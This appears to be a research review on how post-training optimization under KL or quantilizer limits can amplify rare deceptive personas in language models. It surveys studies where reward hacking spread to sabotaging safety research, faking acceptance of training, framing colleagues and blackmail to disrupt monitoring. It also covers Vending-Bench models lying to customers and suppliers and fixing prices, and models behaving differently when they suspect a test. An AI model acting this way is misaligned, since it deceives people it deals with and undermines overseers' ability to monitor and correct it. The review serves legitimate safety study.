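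The Assistant might also change gradually without anything replacing it. Long training that rewards results could stretch its idea of honesty, or turn a habit of gathering resources into a goal. The model would still use the same machinery, as in the forelimb comparison, but the character might eventually resemble nobody in the pretraining text, in which case studying the prior would reveal little about it.

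Pretraining data now includes text about earlier chatbots, which already seems to influence the characters that later models play. Newer base models represent AI assistants more fully, so post-training starts from a closer match to the intended assistant. That representation includes the misbehaviour people have reported as well as the helpful behaviour.

How far a model has drifted from its prior depends partly on the anchor. A tight KL budget measured from the base model keeps outputs near the pretraining distribution, where personas are most likely to describe the model's behavior well, while a loose budget leaves more room for behavior that no persona explains. If developers repeatedly replace the anchor with their latest model, each stage can stay within its budget while the total distance from the prior keeps growing.

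## By how much can anchored optimization amplify a harmful persona?

Any limit on departure from the anchor also limits how far a persona's weight can rise, but the increase can still be large. A quantilizer that samples from the best 1% of outputs could turn a persona behind one text in a hundred into the source of nearly every text, if that persona's outputs score highest.

### Ceilings on a persona's weight

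A quantilizer multiplies the probability of any output by at most 1/q. Each persona contributes a part of that probability, and each part grows by the same factor. A persona with weight w in the anchor therefore ends up with a weight w′ of at most w/q. The exact figure is

w′ = w · s/q,

where s is the share of the persona's outputs that score above the cut-off. The persona reaches the ceiling only if all its outputs do.

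Under best-of-n, the chosen output can come from a persona only if at least one of the n draws did. If each draw independently comes from the persona with probability w, the chance of at least one such draw is 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ, which is never more than nw. With w = 0.01 and n = 100, this chance is 63%.

A KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. The persona's new weight is

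w′ = w · A/Z,

where A is the average of exp(r/β) over the persona's outputs and Z is the same average over all the anchor's outputs. This has a ceiling only if the rewards have limits. Kang shows that when every reward lies between −B and B, no output's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2B/β) in either direction. For rewards between 0 and 1, that factor is exp(1/β), or about 148 at β = 0.2 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. The limit also works downwards, so a KL penalty never removes a persona completely.

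| Method | KL divergence from the anchor | Highest possible weight if w = 0.01 | Highest possible weight if w = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | ln(1/q) = 4.6 nats | 100% | 10% |
| Best-of-100 | at most ln n − (n − 1)/n = 3.6 nats | 63% | 9.5% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2, rewards from 0 to 1 | depends on the rewards | 60% | 13% |

A KL budget of ln(1/w) nats is enough to make a persona with prior weight w certain, because the anchor already gives each of the persona's texts at least w times the probability that the persona gives it. The full ln(1/w) is needed if no other persona would write the same texts, and less is needed if some would. That is 4.6 nats for w = 0.01, 6.9 for w = 0.001 and 13.8 for one in a million. Rarity is weak protection, since making a persona ten times rarer raises this amount by only 2.3 nats.

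Partial shifts are cheaper still. Raising a persona from w to v costs at most

v ln(v/w) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − w)),

so going from 1% to 50% takes about 1.6 nats.

### Three personas and one cut-off

Suppose a base model drafts business plans, writing as an honest adviser 90% of the time, a careless one 9% and a deceptive one 1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps the highest-scoring 1% of the drafts. The table shows three ways the scores might be distributed.

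| How deceptive drafts score | Honest drafts in the top 1% | Careless drafts in the top 1% | Deceptive drafts in the top 1% | Deceptive share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better than honest ones | 0.5% | none | 55% | 55% |
| The same as honest ones | 1.1% | none | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Worse than honest ones | 1.11% | none | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When deceptive drafts score much better than honest ones, honest drafts make up 0.45 of the available percentage point (90% × 0.5%) and deceptive drafts make up 0.55 (1% × 55%). When the two score alike, the deceptive share rises from 1% to 1.1%, but only because the careless drafts have dropped out.

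The anchor, q and the KL divergence are the same in every row. The anchor limits how much a persona's share can change, and the scores determine whether it rises or falls. A developer who monitored only the divergence would see 4.6 nats each time and couldn't tell a model that had become mostly deceptive from one that had become more honest. Even when the deceptive share reaches 55%, the change in the mix of personas accounts for only 1.9 of those nats. The rest comes from selecting higher-scoring drafts within each persona.

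A persona can gain without a higher average score, because a quantilizer selects only from the top of the range. A KL penalty also favours personas whose rewards vary more. If a persona's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, its average of exp(r/β) is exp(m/β + σ²/2β²). If the honest and deceptive advisers have the same mean but standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15, the deceptive adviser gains on the honest one by a factor of 12 at β = 0.05. Risky schemes can therefore do well under selection even if most of them fail.

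The shift can also be sudden. If all of a persona's outputs score a margin g above everyone else's, it becomes the majority once

g/β > ln((1 − w)/w).

For w = 0.01 and g = 0.2, this happens when β falls below about 0.044. For a persona a tenth as common, the threshold is about 0.029. Lowering β by about a third therefore offsets a tenfold reduction in the persona's weight.

A different limit applies when a checker gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. As β approaches zero, the KL-penalized solution becomes the anchor restricted to successful outputs, which is the same as a quantilizer with q equal to the anchor's success rate. If the anchor succeeds half the time, no persona can more than double its weight, but if it succeeds one time in a thousand, the limit is a thousandfold increase. So a rare persona has the most room to grow when the training tasks are very hard.

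### Amplification in practice

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) examines what happens when an automated judge overrates a rare kind of bad output. In one experiment, a Qwen model answered trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, so the researchers could calculate the KL-penalized solution exactly. The model initially gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. When the researchers told the judge to reward agreement with the user, the error rate rose to 37.7% at β = 0.25, a twelvefold increase.

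In another experiment, they trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded thorough documentation, which happened to favour notes with invented vital signs, such as a pulse that nobody had measured. Before training, the model invented three or more vital signs in 1.6% of notes, and after 128 training updates it did so in 19.8%. The notes' average acceptability, as scored by a stronger language model standing in for physicians, fell from 0.651 to 0.563.

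The researchers had already tried to correct the judge before that training, using eight labelled notes drawn from the base model. The correction failed because so few ordinary notes contain invented vital signs. They then drew eight notes by a method they call envelope sampling, which favours outputs that could become common under some plausible correction of the judge. After training against the judge corrected with these notes, the rate of invented vital signs was 1.0% and acceptability was 0.658. In the trivia experiment, the error rate stayed above 33% with 256 labels on ordinary samples but fell to 2.1% with the same number on envelope samples. Inspecting an anchor's typical outputs can therefore miss rare problems that optimization will amplify.

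These experiments tracked bad outputs, not personas. An invented pulse might come from a deceptive character, a careless one, or no character at all.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring persona weights, because they controlled the pretraining text and could recognize its sources in the output. They pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text that included sets of worked solutions, each with its own format. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. One model started with 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another. Within one pass through the training questions, it used the 28% format almost exclusively. In a different model, raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 kept some solutions in a less favoured format.

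The format that took over was usually the one with the highest accuracy at the start, as the formulas would suggest. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of one format in the pretraining text, the model began with a similar mix, yet training drove it to the less accurate format and its accuracy dropped. Near-total takeover is also more than the ideal solution would usually produce. With a pass-or-fail reward and a weak penalty, each format's final share of the answers to a question should be proportional to its starting share times its accuracy, so a format that sometimes succeeds should survive. The ceilings hold exactly for a quantilizer or for best-of-n, but the KL formula is only a guide for a trained network, because real training can overshoot the ideal solution and occasionally moves in the wrong direction.

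### Is a more powerful quantilizer always more dangerous?

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. Keeping the best of many samples draws on more unusual sources and also selects for capable agents, who can do more damage if they have bad aims. With a single sample, the system is about as safe as a typical good person, but it is also about as unlikely as that person to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry.

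This is correct as a statement about guarantees. The same factor of 1/q limits how much optimization can amplify any output, good or bad. At q = 0.01, a brilliant honest plan that appears once in a thousand samples can become at most one in ten, and so can a brilliant plan for fraud. Because both plans share this limit, raising it for the honest plan also raises it for the fraudulent one.

Jermyn's claim is too strong as a prediction. When honest and deceptive drafts score alike in the three-persona example, every draft comes from the top 1%, yet the deceptive share barely changes. When deceptive drafts score worse, the quantilizer is both more powerful and less often deceptive. Power and danger rise together only if the score doesn't separate honest work from deceptive work. Part of Jermyn's worry still holds, because the few deceptive drafts that get through are the highest-scoring of their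 kind and may be the most convincing.

Carey's experiments are a weak test of the argument. Quantilizers beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot, and not on a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. None of the tasks involved anything like a deceptive persona, so the experiments test the effects of a flawed reward and provide little evidence about dangerous agents.

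One reply to Jermyn's essay objects to the comparison because quantilizers are meant to be safer than conventional optimizers in cases where the training distribution is safe and a little filtering is enough. It also predicts that unsafe training text will matter more than the amount of filtering. In the ceiling w/q, however, the two matter equally. Making the deceptive persona ten times rarer lowers the ceiling as much as selecting ten times less strictly, but it doesn't reduce the optimizer's power.

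Jermyn also doubts that quantilizers are worth the computing power they need, and thinks that training a larger model for longer would probably be a better use of it. Finding one output in the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples, so each further 2.3 nats of selection requires ten times as many. A reply suggests training a second model on the selected outputs, which would avoid repeating the search for every question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weakening optimization restricts an agent's planning across the board and significantly reduces its performance, and doesn't expect the method to be worthwhile.

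The alternatives involve the same trade-off. Jermyn considers prompting the model to write as an "extremely capable" good person, which also selects among texts. If one text in a hundred fits that description, then by Bayes' rule the prompt can multiply a persona's weight by up to 100, the same maximum as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

### Long tasks

An agent that maintains software or runs a business makes hundreds of decisions, so a limit on each decision can be only a weak limit on the whole sequence. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses every action. No single action becomes more than twice as likely, but a sequence of ten can become about a thousand times as likely, and a sequence of twenty about a million times. Even q = 0.9 allows a factor of about 38,000 over a hundred actions.

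The same thing happens within a single answer. Beirami and colleagues extend their analysis to a blockwise version of best-of-n, which generates a passage in blocks and picks the best of n candidates for each block. The bound on KL divergence grows with the number of blocks. With n = 4, it is 0.64 nats for one block and 6.4 nats for ten.

Selection also compounds if developers retrain the anchor on selected outputs. Three rounds at q = 0.1 have the same ceiling as one round at q = 0.001. Another reply to Jermyn proposes something like this retraining, gradually improving how the model portrays a fairly good biologist instead of asking at once for a superhuman one. Jermyn replies that a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

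If each action carries its own separate hidden cost, the amplification does not multiply across actions, and quantilizing each one raises the expected total cost by a factor of at most 1/q, however long the task. The amplification can be much larger when harm requires several unusual actions together. For example, if sabotage takes five steps, each of which an honest agent would take by chance once in a thousand times, the chance of all five is 10⁻¹⁵. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 at every step could raise that chance to 10⁻⁵, which is ten billion times higher.

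One response is to limit the agent's whole policy, its rule for acting in every situation. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* does this for a standard model of repeated decisions, treating the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward. It generalizes an analysis that assumes the costs of separate rounds are independent, in which case harm adds up across rounds instead of multiplying. It also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best such policy, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

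Another response is to set one KL budget for the whole episode. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model's total KL divergence equals the expected sum of its divergences at each step. A budget of 10 nats over a thousand actions therefore allows an average of 0.01 nats per action, which seems very tight. Forcing an honest agent to carry out the five-step sabotage would take five times 6.9 nats, or about 35, far over the budget.

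But the optimizer can switch personas instead. If a deceptive persona with a weight of 0.01 would carry out the sabotage as a matter of course, adopting it adds at most 4.6 nats of KL divergence over the whole episode. After the first telling action, the anchor assigns high probability to further deception, so the later steps add little or no divergence. Cohen and colleagues use the same fact in a proof: a policy with a fixed weight in a Bayesian mixture has a bounded KL divergence from that mixture, no matter how long the episode lasts. With a hundred bad acts instead of five, forcing each one would add about 690 nats, while adopting the persona would still add at most 4.6.

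The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ was therefore misleading for an anchor that contains such a persona, because it was calculated as if the five steps were independent. In a mixture, the steps tend to occur together, and the anchor already gives the whole sabotage a probability close to 1%.

Averages per token hide this kind of switch. Spread over a thousand tokens, 4.6 nats is less than 0.005 nats per token, which could easily be mistaken for a harmless change of style. Limiting each decision doesn't necessarily prevent the switch. If no action may more than double in probability, seven actions together still allow a factor of 128, which is enough in principle to take a persona from 1% to near certainty.

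This argument has two conditions. The network has to keep a persona consistent over the episode, as an ideal Bayesian mixture would, because if the character drifts, the optimizer must move away from the prior again to restore it. The score also has to favour the persona where it behaves differently from the others. A deceptive agent that acts honestly until the final step gains nothing from selection on earlier steps, but it can still gain from a reward for the final result, which applies to the whole episode. This is one reason to prefer limits on the time horizon used in training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes training that excludes outcomes beyond a short horizon, and argues that this needn't harm performance on shorter tasks.

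### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The ceiling on amplification under a KL penalty depends on the reward being bounded. Some rewards are unbounded, such as a trading program's profit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail badly for such rewards if their errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

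Suppose, for example, that errors exceed t with probability 1/t³. Under the anchor, one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises the average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the anchor of about 0.15 nats. Errors above a million occur in one output in 10¹⁸, and producing them once in 100,000 outputs also raises the average reward by at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. Policies that target still larger, rarer errors can achieve the same gain with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the probability of an error above t were instead e⁻ᵗ, the same gain would require about 10 nats, however large the targeted errors were.

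The result is a policy with an enormous proxy reward that behaves like the anchor almost all the time, so it is no more useful than the anchor. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The name overstates their result, because they proved only that the benefit of optimization disappears. Whether there is a catastrophe depends on what the policy does in the rare cases when it departs from the anchor.

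That question matters for personas because KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare persona becomes many times more likely, as long as the persona remains fairly rare. Raising a persona's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence could raise that probability by a factor of at most 1.09. For a persona that causes serious harm each time it appears, one in a hundred may be far too often.

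Changing the selection method may not restore the benefit. Kwa and colleagues also considered keeping only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the errors in the reward are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true quality does, the average true quality of the remaining outputs returns to the anchor's as the threshold rises. If the errors are instead light-tailed but still independent, and true quality has no upper limit, relaxing a KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

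The two open reward models they tested seemed to be of the safer kind. They scored tens of thousands of sampled texts, and most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts that one of the models would greatly overrate. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would have moved the language model 13 nats from its prior and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They didn't search every possible text, so more extreme errors may exist.

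Light-tailed errors alone don't prevent true quality from falling. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured shouldn't happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that they are not independent. They give the example of a reward model that is accurate on excellent and terrible answers but erratic on ordinary ones, so the highest scores could go to ordinary answers that it has overrated. They also point out that a KL penalty doesn't force training to find the low-divergence policies in their proof, and that capping the reward rules such policies out. But capping is a problem when real outcomes are heavy-tailed, because a trading program with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

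Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which charges more for large increases in probability. For an order α greater than 1, it is

D_α(π‖P) = ln(average over π of (π(y)/P(y))^(α−1)) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence. As α grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output's probability has risen, which is what a quantilizer limits. Raising a persona's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred requires a divergence of 4.6 nats at order 2, compared with 0.08 nats for KL divergence.

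The best policy under a Rényi limit of order α also lies between the KL-penalized policy and a quantilizer. It drops every output whose reward r is below some threshold t and multiplies the probability of each remaining output by a factor proportional to (r − t)^(1/(α−1)). At order 2, this factor grows linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. At very high orders, it is nearly the same for every output above the threshold, so the policy is close to a quantilizer.

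Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the average proxy reward can rise, for a family of heavy-tailed rewards whose tails are lighter than a power law such as 1/t³. For the same family, they also show that the best-of-n reward grows no faster than a power of log n. In their experiments, Rényi penalties of higher order reduced extreme rewards and kept the proxy closer to a "gold" reward than a KL penalty did. They had to create the heavy tails by distorting the rewards or attacking the reward model, because open reward models often looked light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

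## When does a harmful persona score better than an honest one?

Anchored optimization makes a harmful persona more common only if its outputs score well compared with those of other personas. So one way to judge a reward is to ask what kind of writer would tend to earn it. Someone who writes a correct proof is probably a good mathematician, but the most persuasive sales pitch could come from an honest enthusiast or a liar.

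### What a very good answer suggests about its author

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, which treats fine-tuning with a KL penalty as conditioning on success, warns that very good answers are evidence of an AI author. An exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly came from a program by 2022. The paper applies the same reasoning to a prompt implying that someone has fully solved AI alignment within a year. The model may give human authorship such a low probability that the likelier author is a deceptive AI publishing a false solution to manipulate its readers. The model would then write what it predicts such an AI would write.

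This could happen even if no such AI has ever existed, because the model only has to assign some probability to one existing. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent either. A human researcher who did their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence would be a dangerous source of advice, and so would a model of similar ability.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly a hostile AI could become the likely author of a successful text. Suppose that one author in a thousand is a hostile AI, and that AIs always succeed at the task. The table gives the probability that a successful text comes from a hostile AI, first if all other authors are human, and then if there are also nine helpful AIs for every hostile one.

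| Chance that a human author succeeds | Hostile share of successes, no helpful AIs | Hostile share of successes, with helpful AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 9.9% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 10% |

Human authors drop out as tasks get harder, whether or not helpful AIs are among the possible authors. Without helpful AIs, only hostile AIs remain, but with them the hostile share never exceeds one in ten. So the danger depends on both how hard the task is and who else could do it. For most tasks, many of the people who succeed are honest experts, and selecting for success favours them over careless or fraudulent authors.

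*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers prompts that would make trustworthy AIs more probable, such as one describing a world where all the major laboratories use a safer method to build AI. But the prompt's writer needs some idea of what that method is. If the model assigns zero probability to the method working, the prompt makes mistakes or manipulation more probable instead.

Prompts can rule out AI authors only up to a point. For example, a prompt could include news that a disaster had destroyed the world's chip factories, which would make new AIs unlikely. But a powerful AI that already existed could have faked the news. If the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 probability to the existence of such a hostile AI, then any evidence less likely than that under ordinary circumstances points to the AI. The paper adds that the model might instead infer that research is simply further along, which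 would limit how strange its explanations become.

Drawing many samples, as best-of-n does, doesn't always add to the risk. If each sample independently has probability p of coming from a hostile AI, one such sample should turn up in about 1/p draws. But if the model puts all its probability on one kind of author, hostile or not, and only its users are unsure which, then either every sample is safe or none is, and drawing more makes no difference.

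The argument is stronger for prompts than for scores. If a prompt introduces a brilliant result, any author who could have produced it becomes more likely, even if the network can't write anything as good. A score based on checking the result favours only personas whose outputs pass, and the same network writes every persona's outputs. Imitating a superintelligence doesn't let the network prove a theorem beyond its own ability, so this persona scores better than an honest expert only if the network does better mathematics in that role. This is possible, because a faithful imitation of a human expert includes human mistakes, but the advantage is much smaller than the chess example suggests.

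One of the paper's proposed remedies is to limit how much capability developers try to draw out by conditioning. On this view, conditioning is safe only for abilities below human level, and developers need other methods beyond that point.

### Praise that is too good to be true

Describing a character as extremely capable can also make its answers less accurate. Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* compares a prompt that introduces Alice, a smart and honest assistant, with one that introduces Jane, who has an IQ of 9000 and a computer of unlimited power. A truthful writer would be unlikely to describe anyone as Jane is described, so the model treats her as more likely to be fictional. Fictional geniuses often make stupid mistakes when the plot requires it, so Nardo expects Jane to answer questions less accurately than Alice.

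Adding an assurance that the story is true doesn't solve the problem, because the model processes it as part of the same text, and an unreliable narrator could have written it too.

The effect on optimization depends on the reward. If the reward checks the answers, optimization will make a character who only sounds clever less likely. It may favor the same character if the reward comes from a judge who is impressed by jargon. Fiction could also bring in worse traits than incompetence, since the intelligent characters in films are usually villains, according to a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Nardo quotes. Nardo argues from how fiction works rather than from an experiment, so we can't tell from the argument how large the effect is.

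### When does lying pay?

A dishonest agent can do everything an honest one can, and it can also lie, so its best available score is at least as high if nobody checks for lies. But characters in text rarely play their best strategy. Many fictional swindlers get caught, and many real ones never learn to do the work they pretend to do, so we need an experiment to find out how well dishonest personas score.

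When an optimized model does lie or cheat, there are three possible explanations:

- **An existing persona grew stronger.** Other traits of that persona should then appear in unrelated tasks.
- **The model learned a new habit**, such as a trick for passing tests. The habit should stay close to the tasks that taught it.
- **The model followed an instruction**, such as an order to win at any cost. The behaviour should stop when the instruction changes.

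These can occur together, and most experiments can't fully separate them.

### Sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. The models wrote competing messages about real products, election candidates and news stories. Twenty simulated readers with different biographies then chose between two messages. In the simpler of two training methods, the models learned to imitate the messages most readers preferred. A separate language model checked messages on new subjects for false or harmful content.

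| Behaviour | Model | Before training | After training on preferred messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting products | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Misrepresenting products | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Disinformation in election messages | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Disinformation in election messages | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% |

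The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful, so obedience doesn't explain the increases in dishonesty. It also isn't clear that readers rewarded dishonesty. Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often after training, but its sales messages beat those it wrote before training only 50.08% of the time. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation.

Selection alone also can't explain the largest increase. Picking the better of two drafts can at most double how often a behaviour occurs, but Qwen's disinformation on social media rose 2.4-fold. Training on the chosen messages must have added something, perhaps a general habit of exaggerating. El and Zou tested each model on the kind of message it had learned to write, so we can't tell from their results whether it picked up such a habit or a dishonest persona that would also lie elsewhere.

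### Cheating on flawed tests

Experiments with programming tasks are more informative, because researchers have checked whether cheating spreads to other behaviour. A model can reward hack, for example, by writing a program that passes a flawed test without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about several such tricks, using either hints in the prompt or invented documents. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on tasks where the tricks worked. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned to cheat and also began to pretend to accept their training, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

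Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with openly available models at the UK AI Security Institute. One trick was to end the program with a success code before any tests ran. In the runs with hints, the prompt described the tricks but told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings.

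The researchers then put the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, an AI trading assistant discovers that its employer will expand the AI programme if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can frame a colleague. In another, the AI can use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that monitors AIs. The table shows how often models misbehaved in five of the worst runs.

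| Model and how it learned the tricks | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Gave harmful answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, hints | 18% | 1% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, hints | 27% | 7% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, hints | 4% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 65% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 25% | 9% | 2.1% |

The pattern looks more like a set of traits that appear when the model has something to gain than like a single harmful persona, which would be expected to give more harmful answers to general questions too. The increases were also inconsistent. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, showed little change in the runs with hints, and Olmo 7B shifted slightly towards misconduct even when trained on tasks without loopholes.

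Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that correct programs would fail. An honest programmer had almost no chance of a reward. The model could pass by ending the program early or by writing the expected outputs directly into the code, and by the end of training it was cheating nearly every time. In five runs, its final average score on ten measures of misconduct was between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that never learned to cheat showed no comparable increase.

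Jose and Stastny also tested whether this spread depends on what a model already associates with cheating. Training the model to cheat did not, by itself, meaningfully change how often it gave consequentialist answers to moral questions, meaning answers that judge actions by their results. They then trained the model on about 19,000 invented documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists. After the same training in cheating, this model gave consequentialist answers significantly more often. It gave them much less often before learning to cheat, so the documents alone don't explain the change.

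This result is the best evidence here that cheating strengthens a wider character. A habit of ending programs early has no obvious connection to moral philosophy unless the model has been trained on text about characters who cheat and are also consequentialists. However, the result comes from one model and one set of tasks, and a looser association between cheating and consequentialism could have produced it without a complete persona.

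In Jose and Stastny's experiment, telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the cheating from spreading to other behavior, although they note that Golechha and colleagues measured no such benefit. If the cheating were only a habit, it is hard to see why permission would affect the model's other behavior.

Models can also learn to cheat from examples, without reinforcement learning. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on demonstrations of cheating at harmless tasks led to misaligned behaviour elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker effect in GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking, the model gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to morally questionable characters, became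 more active on the test questions. This may be an early sign of a persona that hasn't yet affected the answers.

In other models, cheating looks much more like a collection of separate tricks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for loopholes, and they seemed not to carry the tendency from one problem to another. After fine-tuning, the GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. Yet the larger GPT-OSS model showed little sign of wider misconduct in Golechha's experiment, so a model can apparently learn to cheat in many ways without adopting a harmful persona.

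A learned habit is enough to explain the cheating itself. The wider misconduct, where it occurs, fits better with the idea that training strengthens traits the model already associates with people who cheat. None of these experiments shows that those traits form a whole persona from the pretraining text.

### Rewards that favour honest personas

If rewarding a model for cheating strengthens related bad traits, rewarding it for good conduct should strengthen good ones. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. They then compared the result with a model trained for the same amount on only the usual data.

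The model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and 14 of the improvements were statistically significant. On programming tasks with no legitimate solution, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.14 to 0.40. On a general test of misalignment, however, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance. The experiment supports the objection that selection can favour honest experts as well as skilled liars, if the reward distinguishes between them. But a persona that was good at appearing honest to the graders would have gained too.

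Jagadeesh and colleagues also looked for a common factor behind good and bad conduct by comparing evaluation scores across several OpenAI models. The average correlation between two evaluations was only about 0.11. A single factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data. Models seem to have something like a general tendency to behave well or badly, but it doesn't explain most of the variation. A model with one dishonest habit therefore won't necessarily behave badly in other ways.

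### The simulated vending business

The best-known case of an AI lying for profit occurred in a test that involved no training. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model a simulated vending machine business to run for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. The prompt includes an instruction to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance.

Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017.59, beating Gemini 3 Pro's previous record of $5,478.16. It did so partly through dishonesty, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. The model told a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not, and deceived suppliers about how much it had bought in the past. Inc. magazine reports that, in a version with competing businesses, the model invited a rival to join a cartel that would charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also directed rivals to expensive suppliers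 while keeping its own cheap ones secret.

The instruction can't be the only explanation for this behaviour, because other models behaved differently in the same business. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and dropped the other kinds of misconduct. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that that other misconduct returned in the next model examined, Claude Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

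Some models also recognized that they might be doing wrong. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of US antitrust law but later moved towards it anyway. So the instruction supplied the goal, but how far each model would go to reach it depended on the model, presumably because of its training. The simulation can't show whether training strengthened a ruthless business persona or taught a habit of pursuing high scores.

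Anthropic had similar difficulty explaining misconduct outside simulations. When it investigated its models' misaligned behaviour in cybersecurity incidents in 2026, it found no single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had become less common in successive models, and suggested that changes to reinforcement learning and alignment training caused this.

It is also unclear how much lying helps in the vending business. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but Andon Labs suspects that the model's long reasoning used up the space it needed to remember earlier events. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found that all three models deceived suppliers and none colluded on prices. Their average balances ranged from $9,235 to $14,428, so lying alone doesn't explain which models did best. A better test would compare the same model with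 and without effective penalties for lying.

The models may also recognize that the business isn't real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the benchmark's paper and suspected that customer complaints were test questions and that its trading partners were fake. While suspicious, it placed small orders and bargained weakly rather than acting more ruthlessly. But a model that thinks it is playing a game could lie to an imaginary supplier for the same reason that an honest person bluffs at poker, so its behaviour in the simulation is weak evidence of the character it would show in a real business.

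## Does training for a good persona strengthen its opposite?

OpenAI's experiment suggests that rewarding good conduct in one area can improve conduct in others. But in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published in March 2023, Cleo Nardo argued that after developers train a model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which the hero Luigi has an evil counterpart, Waluigi. In Nardo's usage, a Luigi is a persona that is as good as it appears, while a Waluigi has the opposite traits and may hide them.

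*Waluigi Effect*, a 2023 wiki entry by Byrnes, uses the term more loosely, to mean that a prompt can easily switch a model to an opposite personality. That claim is easy to accept, since a suitable prompt can bring out almost any persona in the prior. Nardo's claim is harder to establish because it requires comparing the model before and after training.

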